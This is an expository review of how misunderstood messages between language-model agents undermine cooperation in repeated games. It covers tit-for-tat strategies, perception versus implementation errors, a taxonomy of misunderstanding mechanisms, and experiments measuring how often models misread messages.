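# How misread messages disturb cooperation between language-model agents

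## Background: repeated games, two kinds of error, and agents that talk

A language-model agent is a program that makes its decisions using a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Developers increasingly let such agents deal with one another, for example by having a planning agent hand work to an executing agent, or a buyer's agent bargain with a seller's. When the same agents meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other for earlier conduct, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for self-interested parties. This only works if each side knows roughly what the other did and is likely to do next. Language-model agents get much of that knowledge from messages in ordinary language, which they sometimes misread. An agent that mistakes an offer for a threat may punish a partner that meant well, and the partner may retaliate.

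Game theorists have studied how accidents disturb cooperation since the 1980s, usually modeling an accident as a random flip of a move. Much later, computer scientists began to measure how language models misunderstand each other. Few experiments follow the whole process from an ambiguous sentence to a broken partnership, so tracing it requires combining findings from separate studies, and some of the links between them are inferences.

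### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each. Other numbers work as long as T > R > P > S. Theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

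When a game is repeated, a defection now has consequences later. Axelrod (2000) calls this the "shadow of the future": players who do not know when the game will end have a reason to build up cooperation through reciprocity, even if they care only about themselves. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, give the game a constant probability w of continuing for another round, so its average length is 1/(1 − w) rounds, or ten rounds for w = 0.9. Suppose the partner cooperates first and then copies the last move it saw. Over those ten rounds, a player who always cooperates can expect 30 points, one who always defects can expect 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each later round), and one who alternates between defection and cooperation can expect about 26. With these payoffs, cooperation remains the best answer to a copying partner as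 long as w is at least two thirds. The argument fails if both players can foresee the last round, because nobody can punish a defection in it. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start.

### Tit-for-tat, generous and contrite

The copying partner in this example plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates first, then copies what its partner was last seen to do. Tit-for-tat, the simplest program entered, won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980. But it cannot recover from a mistake when both players use it. If player A defects once by accident, player B defects in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation and cooperates again. They then swap roles every round. Each player scores 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, until another accident, which may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting.

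If mistakes in the two directions are equally likely, all four outcomes of a round occur equally often in the long run, and Boerlijst and colleagues' formula gives an average payoff of 2.25 points. Rarer mistakes do not raise this average, because they also take longer to cancel each other. In this sense, Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. But the average does depend on which kind of mistake is more likely. A formula that Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015) derive for two such players in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that the average falls to about 1.7 if mistaken defections are three times as likely as mistaken cooperation, and rises to about 2.7 if the ratio is reversed.

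Generous tit-for-tat deals with this by forgiving at random. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it answers a perceived defection with cooperation with a fixed probability g. Too little generosity lets quarrels drag on, and too much invites exploitation. The usual value for g is

$$g = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}$$

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves credit this formula to Molander, and an exact rediscovery of the strategy to Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992. Each term prevents one way of exploiting the generous player. A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R in the first round. In the next round it loses R − S unless the generous player forgives it, so its expected loss is (1 − g)(R − S). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the first term. A partner that defects in every round earns T when it is forgiven and P otherwise.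 Its average payoff stays at or below R only if g is no larger than the second term.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first term is 1/3 and the second is 1/2, so g is 1/3. A generous player therefore retaliates against two out of three defections on average. When one of two such players defects by accident, an average of two retaliations follow before one of them forgives.

Nowak and Sigmund found nearly the same number by simulation. According to Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, the simulation started with 99 randomly chosen strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, plus one close to tit-for-tat, and let strategies with higher payoffs spread. At first the strategy closest to constant defection seemed about to wipe out the rest. Then the strategy close to tit-for-tat grew at its expense, and much later a generous strategy with a forgiveness rate close to one third displaced all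 the others. Generosity does badly among defectors, and Boerlijst and colleagues point out that it needs another strategy to establish cooperation first.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, tracks who is in the wrong instead of forgiving at random. Each player is in good or bad standing. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and was punishing a partner in bad standing. The strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. A contrite player that defects by mistake therefore accepts one round of punishment without striking back, and both players then return to cooperation.

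### Two kinds of error and the coin-flip model

Contrition works only if the player at fault knows it is at fault, which depends on the kind of error. In an implementation error, a player does something other than what it intended, and its partner sees the action correctly. For example, an agent tries to transfer a payment but enters the wrong account number, and the partner correctly sees that no money has arrived. In a perception error, the player does what it intended, but the partner believes it did something else. For example, the payment arrives, but the partner overlooks it in the ledger and concludes that it has been cheated.

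The difference between the two kinds of error doesn't matter for plain tit-for-tat, because a player that wrongly sees a defection makes the same move as one that sees cooperation but defects by a slip, and their partner responds to the move. It matters greatly for contrite tit-for-tat, as Boerlijst and colleagues show by following two contrite players round by round. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

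| Error in round 2 | Player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defects by mistake | A | C | D | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | D | C | C |
| A takes B's cooperation for defection | A | C | C | D | C | D |
| | B | C | C | C | D | C |

After the slip, A knows that it was in the wrong and does not retaliate when B punishes it. After the misperception, A defects in round 3 because it believes B provoked it. B knows that it did not, so it treats the defection as unprovoked and punishes it in round 4. A believes it is in good standing, so it counts that punishment as a new offence. Each player follows the rules correctly given its beliefs, but the average payoff drops to 2.5, the same as with plain tit-for-tat.

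Writers on noise do not always distinguish the two kinds of error. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define noise as random errors in implementing a choice and count both generosity and contrition among the remedies. Their finding about contrition does not carry over to errors of perception. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, define noise as a gap between the outcome a person intended for a partner and the outcome the partner got. Their everyday example is an e-mail that goes unanswered because the network is down. In their research, such incidents reduced cooperation when the partner followed strict tit-for-tat. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, simulates the evolution of strategies under both kinds of error. As errors became more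 likely, the strategies that prevailed grew simpler, cooperated less and tolerated fewer defections.

Most of this theory rests on what can be called the coin-flip noise model. Each action, or each observation of an action, turns into its opposite with a fixed probability, independently of what the players have said, how the last round went and whether a flip has just occurred. At an error rate of 1 per cent, two players who meet for a hundred rounds will see two flips on average and have about an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This is a reasonable model of a faulty transmission line, but it is doubtful that misunderstandings of sentences follow the same pattern.

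### What a language-model agent does in its turn

When a language-model agent plays such a game, the program around the model first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt typically contains the rules and payoffs, a record of the earlier rounds and the partner's latest message. The model then writes a reply to the partner and a move, often after some reasoning that the partner does not see. The program extracts the move, works out the points and adds the result to the record for the next prompt. In some games the agents exchange messages before they choose, and in others each message accompanies a move. Unless the program stores notes elsewhere, the prompt is the agent's only source of information about earlier rounds. If the record leaves out an early promise, or if a summary has garbled it, the agent cannot look the promise up.

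In most of these games the messages are what economists call cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't change the payoffs and they bind nobody. An agent can write "I will cooperate" and then defect, and the rules don't penalize it for breaking its word. The term comes from work on strategic communication. In the classic model, from 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much a receiver can learn from a better-informed sender whose interests differ from its own. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) study a different problem, in messages between language models. The sender wants the receiver to understand, but communication still fails because different models reconstruct different tasks from the same words. Agents in a repeated game can face both problems at once, since a partner's message may be insincere and the receiver may also misread it.

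### From intended meaning to action

Yang and colleagues break an exchange into four steps: the task the sender intends, the message, the task the receiver reconstructs from it, and the action the receiver takes. In their example, one agent in a hospital triage system tells another to "prioritise urgent cases". One model may take urgency to mean severe symptoms, and another that time is short. Both readings are sensible, and both models may carry out their version well, but they would put the patients in a different order.

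The same chain applies to games if we replace "task" with "meaning", which also covers offers, threats, promises and accounts of past events. This extends the work of Yang and colleagues, who study the handing over of tasks and whose receivers are not playing a repeated game against the sender. A misreading occurs when the meaning a receiver reconstructs from a message differs from the sender's intended meaning in a way that matters for action. Suppose an agent opens a game with "I'll do whatever you do", meaning that it will start by cooperating and then copy its partner. The receiver takes the sentence as a warning from someone who expects trouble, and it defects in the first round to be safe. It would have cooperated if it had understood the offer. A receiver that merely put the offer into different words would not have misread it, and Yang and colleagues likewise treat differently worded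 descriptions of one task as the same task.

A message's intended meaning is what the sender wants the receiver to understand, which may differ from what the sender plans to do. A lie is therefore not a misreading. If an agent writes "I will cooperate" while planning to defect, and the receiver believes it, the receiver has understood the message as intended.

Not every wrong action comes from a misreading. A receiver may understand that it should ship forty units by Friday and then fill in the order form incorrectly. Yang and colleagues separate the two failures by asking the receiver which task it thought the message described and testing in a separate run whether it can do that task. They note that a receiver sometimes misidentifies the task and still produces something that passes the check.

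A model can also defect by chance, because language models usually draw each next piece of text from a probability distribution. Given the same prompt and the same understanding of it, a model may cooperate nine times and defect the tenth. A single defection after a friendly message is therefore weak evidence of a misreading. An experimenter needs to repeat the run or separately ask the receiver what it understood, and preferably do both.

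The first step of the chain is the hardest to establish. Yang and colleagues take their intended tasks from benchmarks, so they know the right answer before anyone sends a message. In a free-running game, an experimenter has no predefined answer and has to infer what the sending model meant from its instructions, any reasoning it wrote down beforehand, or its next move. The next move is a poor guide if the sender may have been lying.

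### Recorded moves and reported deeds

How much damage a misread message can do depends on what else the receiver knows. In many laboratory games, the environment reports every move exactly, with a prompt line such as "Round 4: you cooperated, your partner defected", and players use messages only to convey intentions. A receiver who misreads a message can still look up past moves, but may misjudge why the partner defected or what the partner will do next. A strict tit-for-tat player would be immune because it responds only to moves. Misreadings do harm in these games only to the extent that an agent lets messages influence its choices. Language-model agents may well do this, since the record and the message reach them as parts of one text.

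Outside the laboratory, the receiver often learns of an action only through a report. A supplier's agent writes that an order "went out on Tuesday", and the buyer's agent, which cannot inspect the warehouse, takes this to mean that the goods arrived on Tuesday. When it finds the shelf empty, it concludes that the supplier broke a promise. Or a seller's agent writes that it "could do 90 on a larger order", and the buyer's agent records a concession to 90 without the condition, so the next quotation of 100 looks like bad faith. When actions are reported, a misreading can amount to a perception error in the game theorists' sense. Tit-for-tat offers no protection here, because it has only the words to copy from. Contrition fails, as it did in the table, because the supplier does not know that the buyer has recorded a defection.

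## The ways an agent comes to misread a message

A misreading can begin before the sender writes anything, while the receiver is interpreting the message, or many rounds later, when the receiver consults a faulty summary. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) draws on nine fields, from linguistics to communication engineering, and reduces the many named causes of misunderstanding to eleven mechanisms. It places each mechanism at one of eight layers, from forming an intention to correcting an error. Eight mechanisms generate a misunderstanding, two amplify an existing one, and one, repair failure, determines whether anyone detects and corrects it.

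Abbaschian offers a conceptual synthesis and does not estimate how often any mechanism operates. The evidence behind the taxonomy comes from studies of people. Only three of the nine dialogues Abbaschian analyses come from documented material, and no second coder checked the analyses.

Parts of the taxonomy do not apply to agents. Agents that exchange only text do not use tone of voice or gesture. People start planning a reply before the other speaker has finished, whereas an agent usually has the complete message before it starts. Most of the other mechanisms have a plausible counterpart in agents. The examples below that involve agents A, B and C are invented, and those taken from studies are cited.

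### Messages that leave too much open

Suppose A and B share a fund, and each decides every round how much to pay in and how much to take out. A writes "I'll hold back this round", meaning that it will take out less. B thinks A will pay in less, so it answers "Then I'm keeping my money too". Abbaschian calls this encoding ambiguity. The sender means one thing, but the receiver picks another meaning that the wording also permits. The ambiguity alone is not a misunderstanding, since B might have guessed correctly.

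A human air traffic controller made such a guess at Tenerife in 1977. In fog, a pilot radioed that his aircraft was "now at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff run. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

A more capable receiver would not necessarily do better. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that if several situations look identical to an agent and each requires a different action, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right one. With k such situations, the best success rate the agent can guarantee is 1/k. Heng also gave a language model a log of changes to a shared setting and asked which version was current. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event, but only 12 to 17 when the event was hidden. Guessing among three possibilities would solve about 13. Longer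 reasoning, added reviewers and majority votes did not help significantly, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact restored the score to 40.

If nothing in B's prompt favours either reading of "hold back", B cannot guarantee better than an even chance of reading it correctly. Real messages are seldom this ambiguous, because earlier rounds usually make one reading more likely. If the prompt contains a clue and B overlooks it, any misreading is due partly to the wording and partly to B's oversight.

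A may also not have decided anything when it wrote the sentence. Abbaschian treats this as a separate problem, intent underspecification, and gives the invented example of a manager who asks a colleague to "look into" an account. The manager rejects the resulting risk analysis, cannot say what was wanted instead, and rephrases the request twice. No wording would have helped, because the manager had not decided what to ask for. The same could easily happen with a language model that is prompted for a message first and a move afterwards, since nothing forces it to choose a move before it writes. If A had no move in mind, B cannot have misread A's intention, but an experimenter who compares B's reading with A's later move will record a misreading whenever the two differ.

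Senders can also leave something out because they assume the receiver already knows it. For example, A's private instructions set the usual split at 60 to 40. A writes "Usual split, please", and B, which hasn't seen those instructions, answers "Half each, then". Abbaschian calls this common-ground overestimation. It is an obvious hazard for agents because each one's prompt can contain instructions and documents that the other has never seen.

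In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar error in agents with private files. Some agents asked a partner to analyse documents that were on the asking agent's own machine. One partner replied "I do NOT hold the prime contract" and suggested where the file probably was. Others relied on assumptions and answered anyway. These answers do more harm, because the asking agent gets no sign that its partner lacks the documents.

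### Errors in working out what the words mean

A sentence that is clear to its author can still be taken to refer to the wrong thing. Suppose B has offered a full order at 55 and then, in passing, half an order at 40. A writes "I accept your last offer", meaning the full order, and B answers "Half an order at 40, then". If B had only said "Agreed", A might not have found out until half the goods arrived. Abbaschian calls this referential misalignment. In the documented human example, a mother asks her daughter Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television. Claire thinks she means the oven alarm, and the mother corrects her in the next turn.

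Errors of scope are similar, except that the receiver misjudges how much a statement covers. A writes "I won't discount both products", meaning it may discount one. B replies "Good, no discounts from either of us", and treats the first discount as a breach. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "scope distortion" more broadly. In their runs, agents that passed on a task sometimes dropped, narrowed or widened its limits, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval. The category includes both agents that misread a limit and agents that understood it but rewrote it carelessly.

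A receiver can also miss a "not" or an "unless". Suppose agent A writes to agent B, "I won't undercut you unless you undercut me". If B misses the negation, it answers "Then I'll cut my prices first", and the damage is immediate. If B misses the condition, it answers "Glad we've ruled out price cuts", and no harm follows until B lowers a price itself. A then undercuts B, as it said it would, and B thinks A has broken an unconditional promise. Abbaschian's taxonomy covers unclear wording and words lost in transmission, but it has no obvious place for this error. Its account of interpretation mostly rests on the assumption that a listener who receives the words also takes in their literal meaning, which may be less safe to assume of language models.

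The closest measurements concern information that disappears as agents relay it. Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues' *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 900 tasks, measures how far identifiers planted in messages travel through a team. On average they got 94 per cent of the way with one of the four models tested, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and 63 per cent with another, Llama 3.1 8B. Constraints were more likely to disappear where one agent had to merge conflicting inputs from several others than in a simple chain. In one example, a configuration agent specified a verified software image, a security agent named a different one, and the deployment agent produced a valid file without the verified image. These results show loss but not necessarily misreading, since the merging agent may have understood both instructions and kept only one. The test for identifiers also requires an exact match, so it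 counts a faithful paraphrase as a loss.

### An offer that looks like a threat

An agent may understand every word of a message and still mistake what the sender is doing with it, such as promising, warning or requesting. Philosophers of language call this act the utterance's illocutionary force, and Abbaschian calls the error illocutionary force mismatch. Suppose agents A and B buy from a supplier that is running short. A writes "If you cut your order, I'll cut mine", as an offer of joint restraint. B answers "Don't threaten me, I'm ordering the full amount". B understands that A will cut its order if B does, but doesn't realize that A wants B to cut. Other examples are a warning that sounds like a threat and a polite refusal that the listener takes as an invitation to keep negotiating.

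Abbaschian describes the receiver's task as an inference from the message to the meaning behind it. In simplified notation,

$$p(m \mid y, k) \propto p(y \mid m, k)\, p(m \mid k)$$

where m is a possible meaning, y is the message as received, and k is everything the receiver already knows or assumes. The probability of a meaning depends on how well it would explain the wording and on how much the receiver expected it beforehand.

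Receivers with different expectations can read the same message in opposite ways. Suppose B believes that an agent making a threat is three times as likely to use A's words as an agent making an offer. If B expects one message in five to be a threat, the odds of a threat are 0.2 × 3 to 0.8 × 1, a probability of 43 per cent, so B thinks an offer is more likely. If B expects two in five, the probability is 67 per cent, and B thinks a threat is more likely.

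In Abbaschian's model, the receiver adopts the reading with the smallest expected loss, which may not be the likelier one. If B gives a probability of 0.57 to an offer and 0.43 to a threat, and mistaking a threat for an offer is twice as harmful to B as the reverse, then treating the message as an offer has an expected loss of 0.43 × 2, or 0.86, against 0.57 for treating it as a threat. B will then prepare for a threat even though it thinks an offer is more likely. If A did mean an offer, Abbaschian's definition counts this as a misunderstanding, because it is based on the meaning the receiver acts on. It may be better to call it caution, since B's best guess about A was right. An experimenter who sees only B's move cannot tell whether B misread the message or was being cautious. The model is a notation for describing such cases. Abbaschian has not fitted it to data, and language models may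 not calculate expected losses at all.

Attributional distortion, one of the amplifying mechanisms, can also lead an agent to misread a message. People tend to explain another person's conduct by character and underweight circumstances. If B concludes from A's supposed threat that A is aggressive, it will expect more threats. In the example above, raising the expected chance of a threat from one in five to two in five is enough to reverse B's reading of the next message. Abbaschian rates the support for this mechanism as moderate and that for the other ten as high. These ratings reflect how many research fields support a mechanism, not its strength, and the work on attribution comes almost entirely from social psychology. Whether language models lean towards hostile readings is a separate question that experiments can answer.

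### Wrong speakers, invented promises and faulty notes

Confusing who said what is easier to imagine in a program that rereads a transcript than in two people talking. Suppose A writes "C says it will leave the pool next week", and B answers "If you leave, I'm leaving too". B has understood that an agent plans to leave but thinks it is A rather than C. This confusion can also occur with only two agents. Both sides' words reach B in a single prompt, so B may take its own earlier proposal for something A suggested, and later blame A for abandoning it. Abbaschian analyses exchanges between two parties and has no separate mechanism for confusing the speakers.

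The receiver may also read something into a message that the sender didn't say. After a good round, A writes "That worked well for both of us", and B answers "It did, and thanks for promising to keep it up". A made no promise, but if it defects three rounds later, B will see a broken promise as well as a defection.

Abbaschian's presupposition mismatch shows how such an invention could spread. The question "Why did you stop sending the weekly report?" takes for granted that the reports stopped, and listeners often accept such an assumption without noticing it. B's thanks likewise take for granted that A made the promise. If A doesn't object, the promise stays in the transcript, and A may later treat it as something it said.

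In long games, summaries can also cause misreadings. When the transcript no longer fits in the prompt, the program may ask the model to summarise earlier rounds and keep only the summary. Suppose A writes in round 3, "I may have to skip round 8 for maintenance, but I'll make it up to you", and B's summary becomes "A plans to skip rounds". The summary omits the reason, the uncertainty and the offer of compensation, and every later prompt repeats it. When A skips round 8 as announced, B sees only a partner that doesn't contribute, even though B may have understood the message perfectly in round 3.

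In Abbaschian's taxonomy, this is closest to a distortion by the medium. Such a distortion usually makes another misunderstanding worse, but it causes one itself when it changes the content. Abbaschian imagines a similar case in which a minister reads an AI-written summary that omits a letter's hedges, and wrongly concludes that the letter is urgent. The examples of wrong speakers, invented promises and faulty notes are inferred from how agents receive and store text, not taken from recorded games.

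### Misreading in studies of failed systems

Researchers have also collected runs in which teams of agents failed and sorted the failures by cause. Their categories seldom separate misreading from other problems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), for example, groups misinterpretation with information loss and endless conversational loops, both of which can happen without any agent misunderstanding a message.

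*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) provides a much-used collection of 1,642 traces, or step-by-step records of runs, from seven software frameworks for building agent teams. According to Mazumder and colleagues, humans developed its taxonomy of 14 failure types by analysing traces, and a language model acting as judge then extended the labelling. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) summarises one class, inter-agent misalignment, as agents failing to correctly track, interpret or respond to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. Only "interpret" in this definition clearly refers to misreading. The class also includes agents that withhold information and agents whose actions do not match their own reasoning.

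Ishfaq and Melo's work gives some idea of how mixed the class is. They wanted test questions about what one agent should have understood about another, so they looked for misalignment traces in which an agent clearly acted without taking proper account of its partner's role, knowledge or intention. Two coders agreed on 17 of 18 traces in a trial of the criteria. Before the main pass, they set aside 258 misalignment traces from a framework in which the "partner" was a program that only ran code. In the main pass, 39 of 242 traces qualified, or 16 per cent. Including the excluded traces would reduce the share to about 8 per cent.

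Even the 39 are not all misreadings. In one of them, a supervisor agent supplies account passwords to an agent that needs an access token, which could mean it misread the request or ignored it. In another, a coding agent uses the wrong format for a scheduling instruction and the testing agent fails to realise it, which can happen without either agent misreading a message. The share also depends heavily on the system. In traces from the MetaGPT framework, 28 of 53 qualified when the agents ran on GPT-4o and none of 86 when they ran on CodeLlama. Neither 16 nor 8 per cent is a usable estimate of how common misreading is.

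*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides finer counts. The researchers ran debates on questions in finance, medicine, ethics and other fields, and on programming tasks. In most debates, agents first answered independently, then saw one another's answers and explanations and could revise their own. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers classified the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Language models built and applied most of the labels. On a sample of 200 failed debates, the detailed labels scored 0.84 out of 1 for agreement with a reconciled human judgement. A debate could receive several labels, so the shares below overlap.

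| Type of failure | Traces | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents interpret the task, its terms or the answer sought differently | 98 | 3.1% |
| The group treats different answers as the same | 55 | 1.7% |
| Agents misunderstand the question | 351 | 10.9% |
| Agents misread a tool's output or a piece of evidence | 14 | 0.4% |
| Agents ignore a useful correction or warning | 494 | 15.4% |
| Agents ignore or fail to share a tool result or evidence | 300 | 9.3% |
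| Agents communicate relevant information poorly | 29 | 0.9% |

Only the top two rows plausibly describe agents that misread each other, and together they cover at most 153 traces, just under 5 per cent. Misunderstanding the question is more common, but the question comes from the benchmark rather than from another agent. Agents ignored information far more often than they misread it.

The true figure could be higher than 5 per cent, because an agent that appears to ignore a correction may have misunderstood it, and a label based on the transcript alone will often miss this. It could also be lower, because two agents can interpret a question differently before they have exchanged any messages. Pitre and colleagues also found that differences in interpretation were easier to overcome than a wrong framing that the whole group had settled on.

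Shekkizhar and colleagues come closest to studying agents with interests of their own. Their agents acted for different people or organisations, had private files and instructions, and could reach each other only through messages. The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, with recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The researchers tagged events automatically, developed the categories by repeated reading, and checked the important tags against logs of what each agent had done. They identified 20 types of failure. None is misreading as such, although misdirected requests and scope distortion can involve it. The researchers do not claim to know how often each type occurs, so their work cannot be used to estimate how common misreading is.

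They found no run in which an agent checked a partner's factual claim against its source. So an agent that misunderstands a report about a delivery would be unlikely to discover the error by checking the delivery itself.

Agents in these studies mostly had little reason to retaliate. The debaters in Pitre and colleagues' study were looking for the same correct answer, and 374 of Shekkizhar and colleagues' 488 scenarios were cooperative. Misreadings can waste such a team's effort or spoil its answer, but its members gain nothing by punishing one another. Another 58 scenarios set agents against each other in markets and contract negotiations. In the negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements missed gains that both sides could have shared, but the study does not trace these losses to misread messages. None of the study's 20 failure types describes an agent punishing a partner for something the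 partner never did or said.

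## How often models misread, and in which direction

Transcripts of failed runs rarely show what the sender of a message meant, so counting failures in them cannot produce a rate of misreading. Two experiments from September 2026 avoid this problem by fixing the right answer before any model reads a message. Yang and colleagues sent thousands of factual questions to five models and tested which task each model inferred from the question. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents with private preferences negotiate, then tested what a reader of the transcript thought the other side wanted. The first experiment gives a rate of misreading, although for very simple messages. The second provides more evidence about the direction of errors, but these are errors about a partner's preferences, which a reader can get wrong even after understanding every sentence.

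### Five models, the same questions

The messages came from six public collections of factual questions, ranging from trivia to questions that combine several facts. Yang and colleagues put every question into one fixed template, so no language model wrote the messages. They sent 6,629 test messages to five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, for a total of 33,145 message-receiver pairs.

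To find out how a receiver had read a message, the researchers asked it to choose between the intended task, a similar but different task, and "none of these". If a question asked for a particular person or thing, the similar task was to give its category. For the invented question "Who founded this fashion house?", the intended task would be to name the founder, and the similar task would be to say what kind of person the founder was. The other questions had a class as their answer, and their similar task confused a value with an attribute. The researchers tested each pair six times, with new wordings and the options in varying order, and counted both "none of these" and the similar task as misreadings. In a separate run, the receiver answered the question itself without seeing the options.

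Across all pairs, receivers chose a wrong option 4.4 per cent of the time. The table gives each receiver's error rate in per cent, first for all tests and then by the intended task's position among the three options.

| Receiver | All tests | Intended task first | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
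| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 10.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

Most of Nemotron's excess comes from a tendency to avoid the last option, which it showed under all six wordings. Moving the right answer from second place to third should not affect whether a receiver understands the message, so many of these errors probably reflect how Nemotron handles multiple-choice questions. Without the tests that listed the intended task last, Nemotron's rate drops to 3.8 per cent. Mistral then has the highest rate, at 5.5 per cent, almost four times that of Qwen3.6, which has the lowest at 1.5 per cent.

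The rate also varied with the questions, from 2.5 per cent in the collection FreebaseQA to 7.9 per cent in GrailQA. Yang and colleagues stress that the most reliable receiver differed between collections, which would mean that no receiver has one fixed risk of misreading. But this finding also depends partly on the order of the options. Without the tests that listed the intended task last, Qwen3.6 was the most reliable receiver in all six collections, though the least reliable receiver still varied.

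All five models ran at temperature 0, which removes randomness from a model's choice of words. When the researchers repeated the whole test five times, the rate for each collection stayed within 0.07 percentage points. A receiver that misreads a prompt under these conditions will nearly always misread the identical prompt again. Agents in ordinary use often run with some randomness, which the experiment did not cover.

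### Wrong readings with right answers

Answers are a poor guide to whether the receiver understood the message. Receivers gave a wrong answer in 59.5 per cent of pairs, nearly always after choosing the right task, while 32 per cent of misread pairs still passed the answer check. An experimenter who saw only the answers would have counted those misread pairs as successful communication.

Yang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how well they measured interpretation. In FreebaseQA, 72 per cent of misread pairs led to a correct answer, and their totals imply about 76 per cent for pairs that the receiver read correctly. A receiver that had interpreted the question as a request for a category would seldom have given the right name. The check on answers may explain this, because it accepted any answer that mentioned the right name. Or the receiver may have interpreted the question correctly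 when answering it and made a mistake only when choosing between descriptions of tasks. The data do not settle which explanation is right, because the test and the answer came from separate runs. In a game, what matters is how a model interprets a message when it chooses its move, and a questionnaire may not capture that.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict misreadings before a message was sent. Given one message that a receiver misread and one that it read correctly, the network rated the misread one as riskier about 73 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. A similar network trained on wrong answers scored 51 per cent. A language model that judged from the wording alone whether a message was ambiguous scored 55 per cent. Visible ambiguity therefore explains few of these errors, and a sender that checks its draft for ambiguity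 would miss most of them.

Giving the network the identity of the receiving model made its risk estimates much more accurate, mainly because it could learn each receiver's usual error rate. It also improved the ranking of risks across receivers, but much of that gain came from Nemotron's trouble with the last option.

An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner would first have to work out what kind of reader that partner is. Yang and colleagues tested this in a third experiment by giving a classifier some of a receiver's earlier answers to other questions. After twenty answers, the classifier picked the right receiver from the five in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. After five answers, it correctly identified Nemotron in 71 per cent of cases, but it also misidentified each of the other four receivers as Nemotron in 47 to 62 per cent of cases.

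The main limit of these experiments is that the messages were factual questions, which contain no offer, threat or promise and give the receiver nothing to lose by trusting them. Each question also came with only one specific wrong reading, so any other misunderstanding could only show up as "none of these". The rate in a bargaining game could be higher, because conditional offers are easier to misread than trivia questions, or lower, because earlier rounds often make clear what a partner means. The figures of 2 to 5 per cent show that current mid-sized models misread even plain messages, but they don't estimate how often agents misread each other's proposals.

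### Negotiators who read their own wishes into others

Li and colleagues' agents negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Each agent had a private table of how many points each outcome was worth to it. The two sides had opposed interests on one issue. Two other issues mattered much more to one side than to the other, so both agents could gain by trading concessions. A fourth issue mattered little to either side, and on the fifth, both wanted the same outcome. Because there were only 3,125 possible packages, the researchers could calculate what each one was worth to each side.

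They ran 40 scenarios with two families of models, which they do not name. They swapped the models between the two seats, and told the agents either to describe their priorities truthfully or that they could misrepresent them. Of the 160 resulting negotiations, 154 ended in a deal, after about six turns on average. The agents were polite and made concessions, but their deals lost an average of 20.5 per cent of the available joint value. In all but one of the deals, the agents could have made one side better off without hurting the other. The average loss was 19.5 per cent for agents told to be truthful and 21.6 per cent for those allowed to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

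In 76.6 per cent of deals, the agents missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Human negotiators often make this mistake because they assume that whatever is good for them must be bad for the other side. But a package drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would also have missed it about 75 per cent of the time, so the agents were no better than chance at noticing their common interest, and there is no sign that they were worse.

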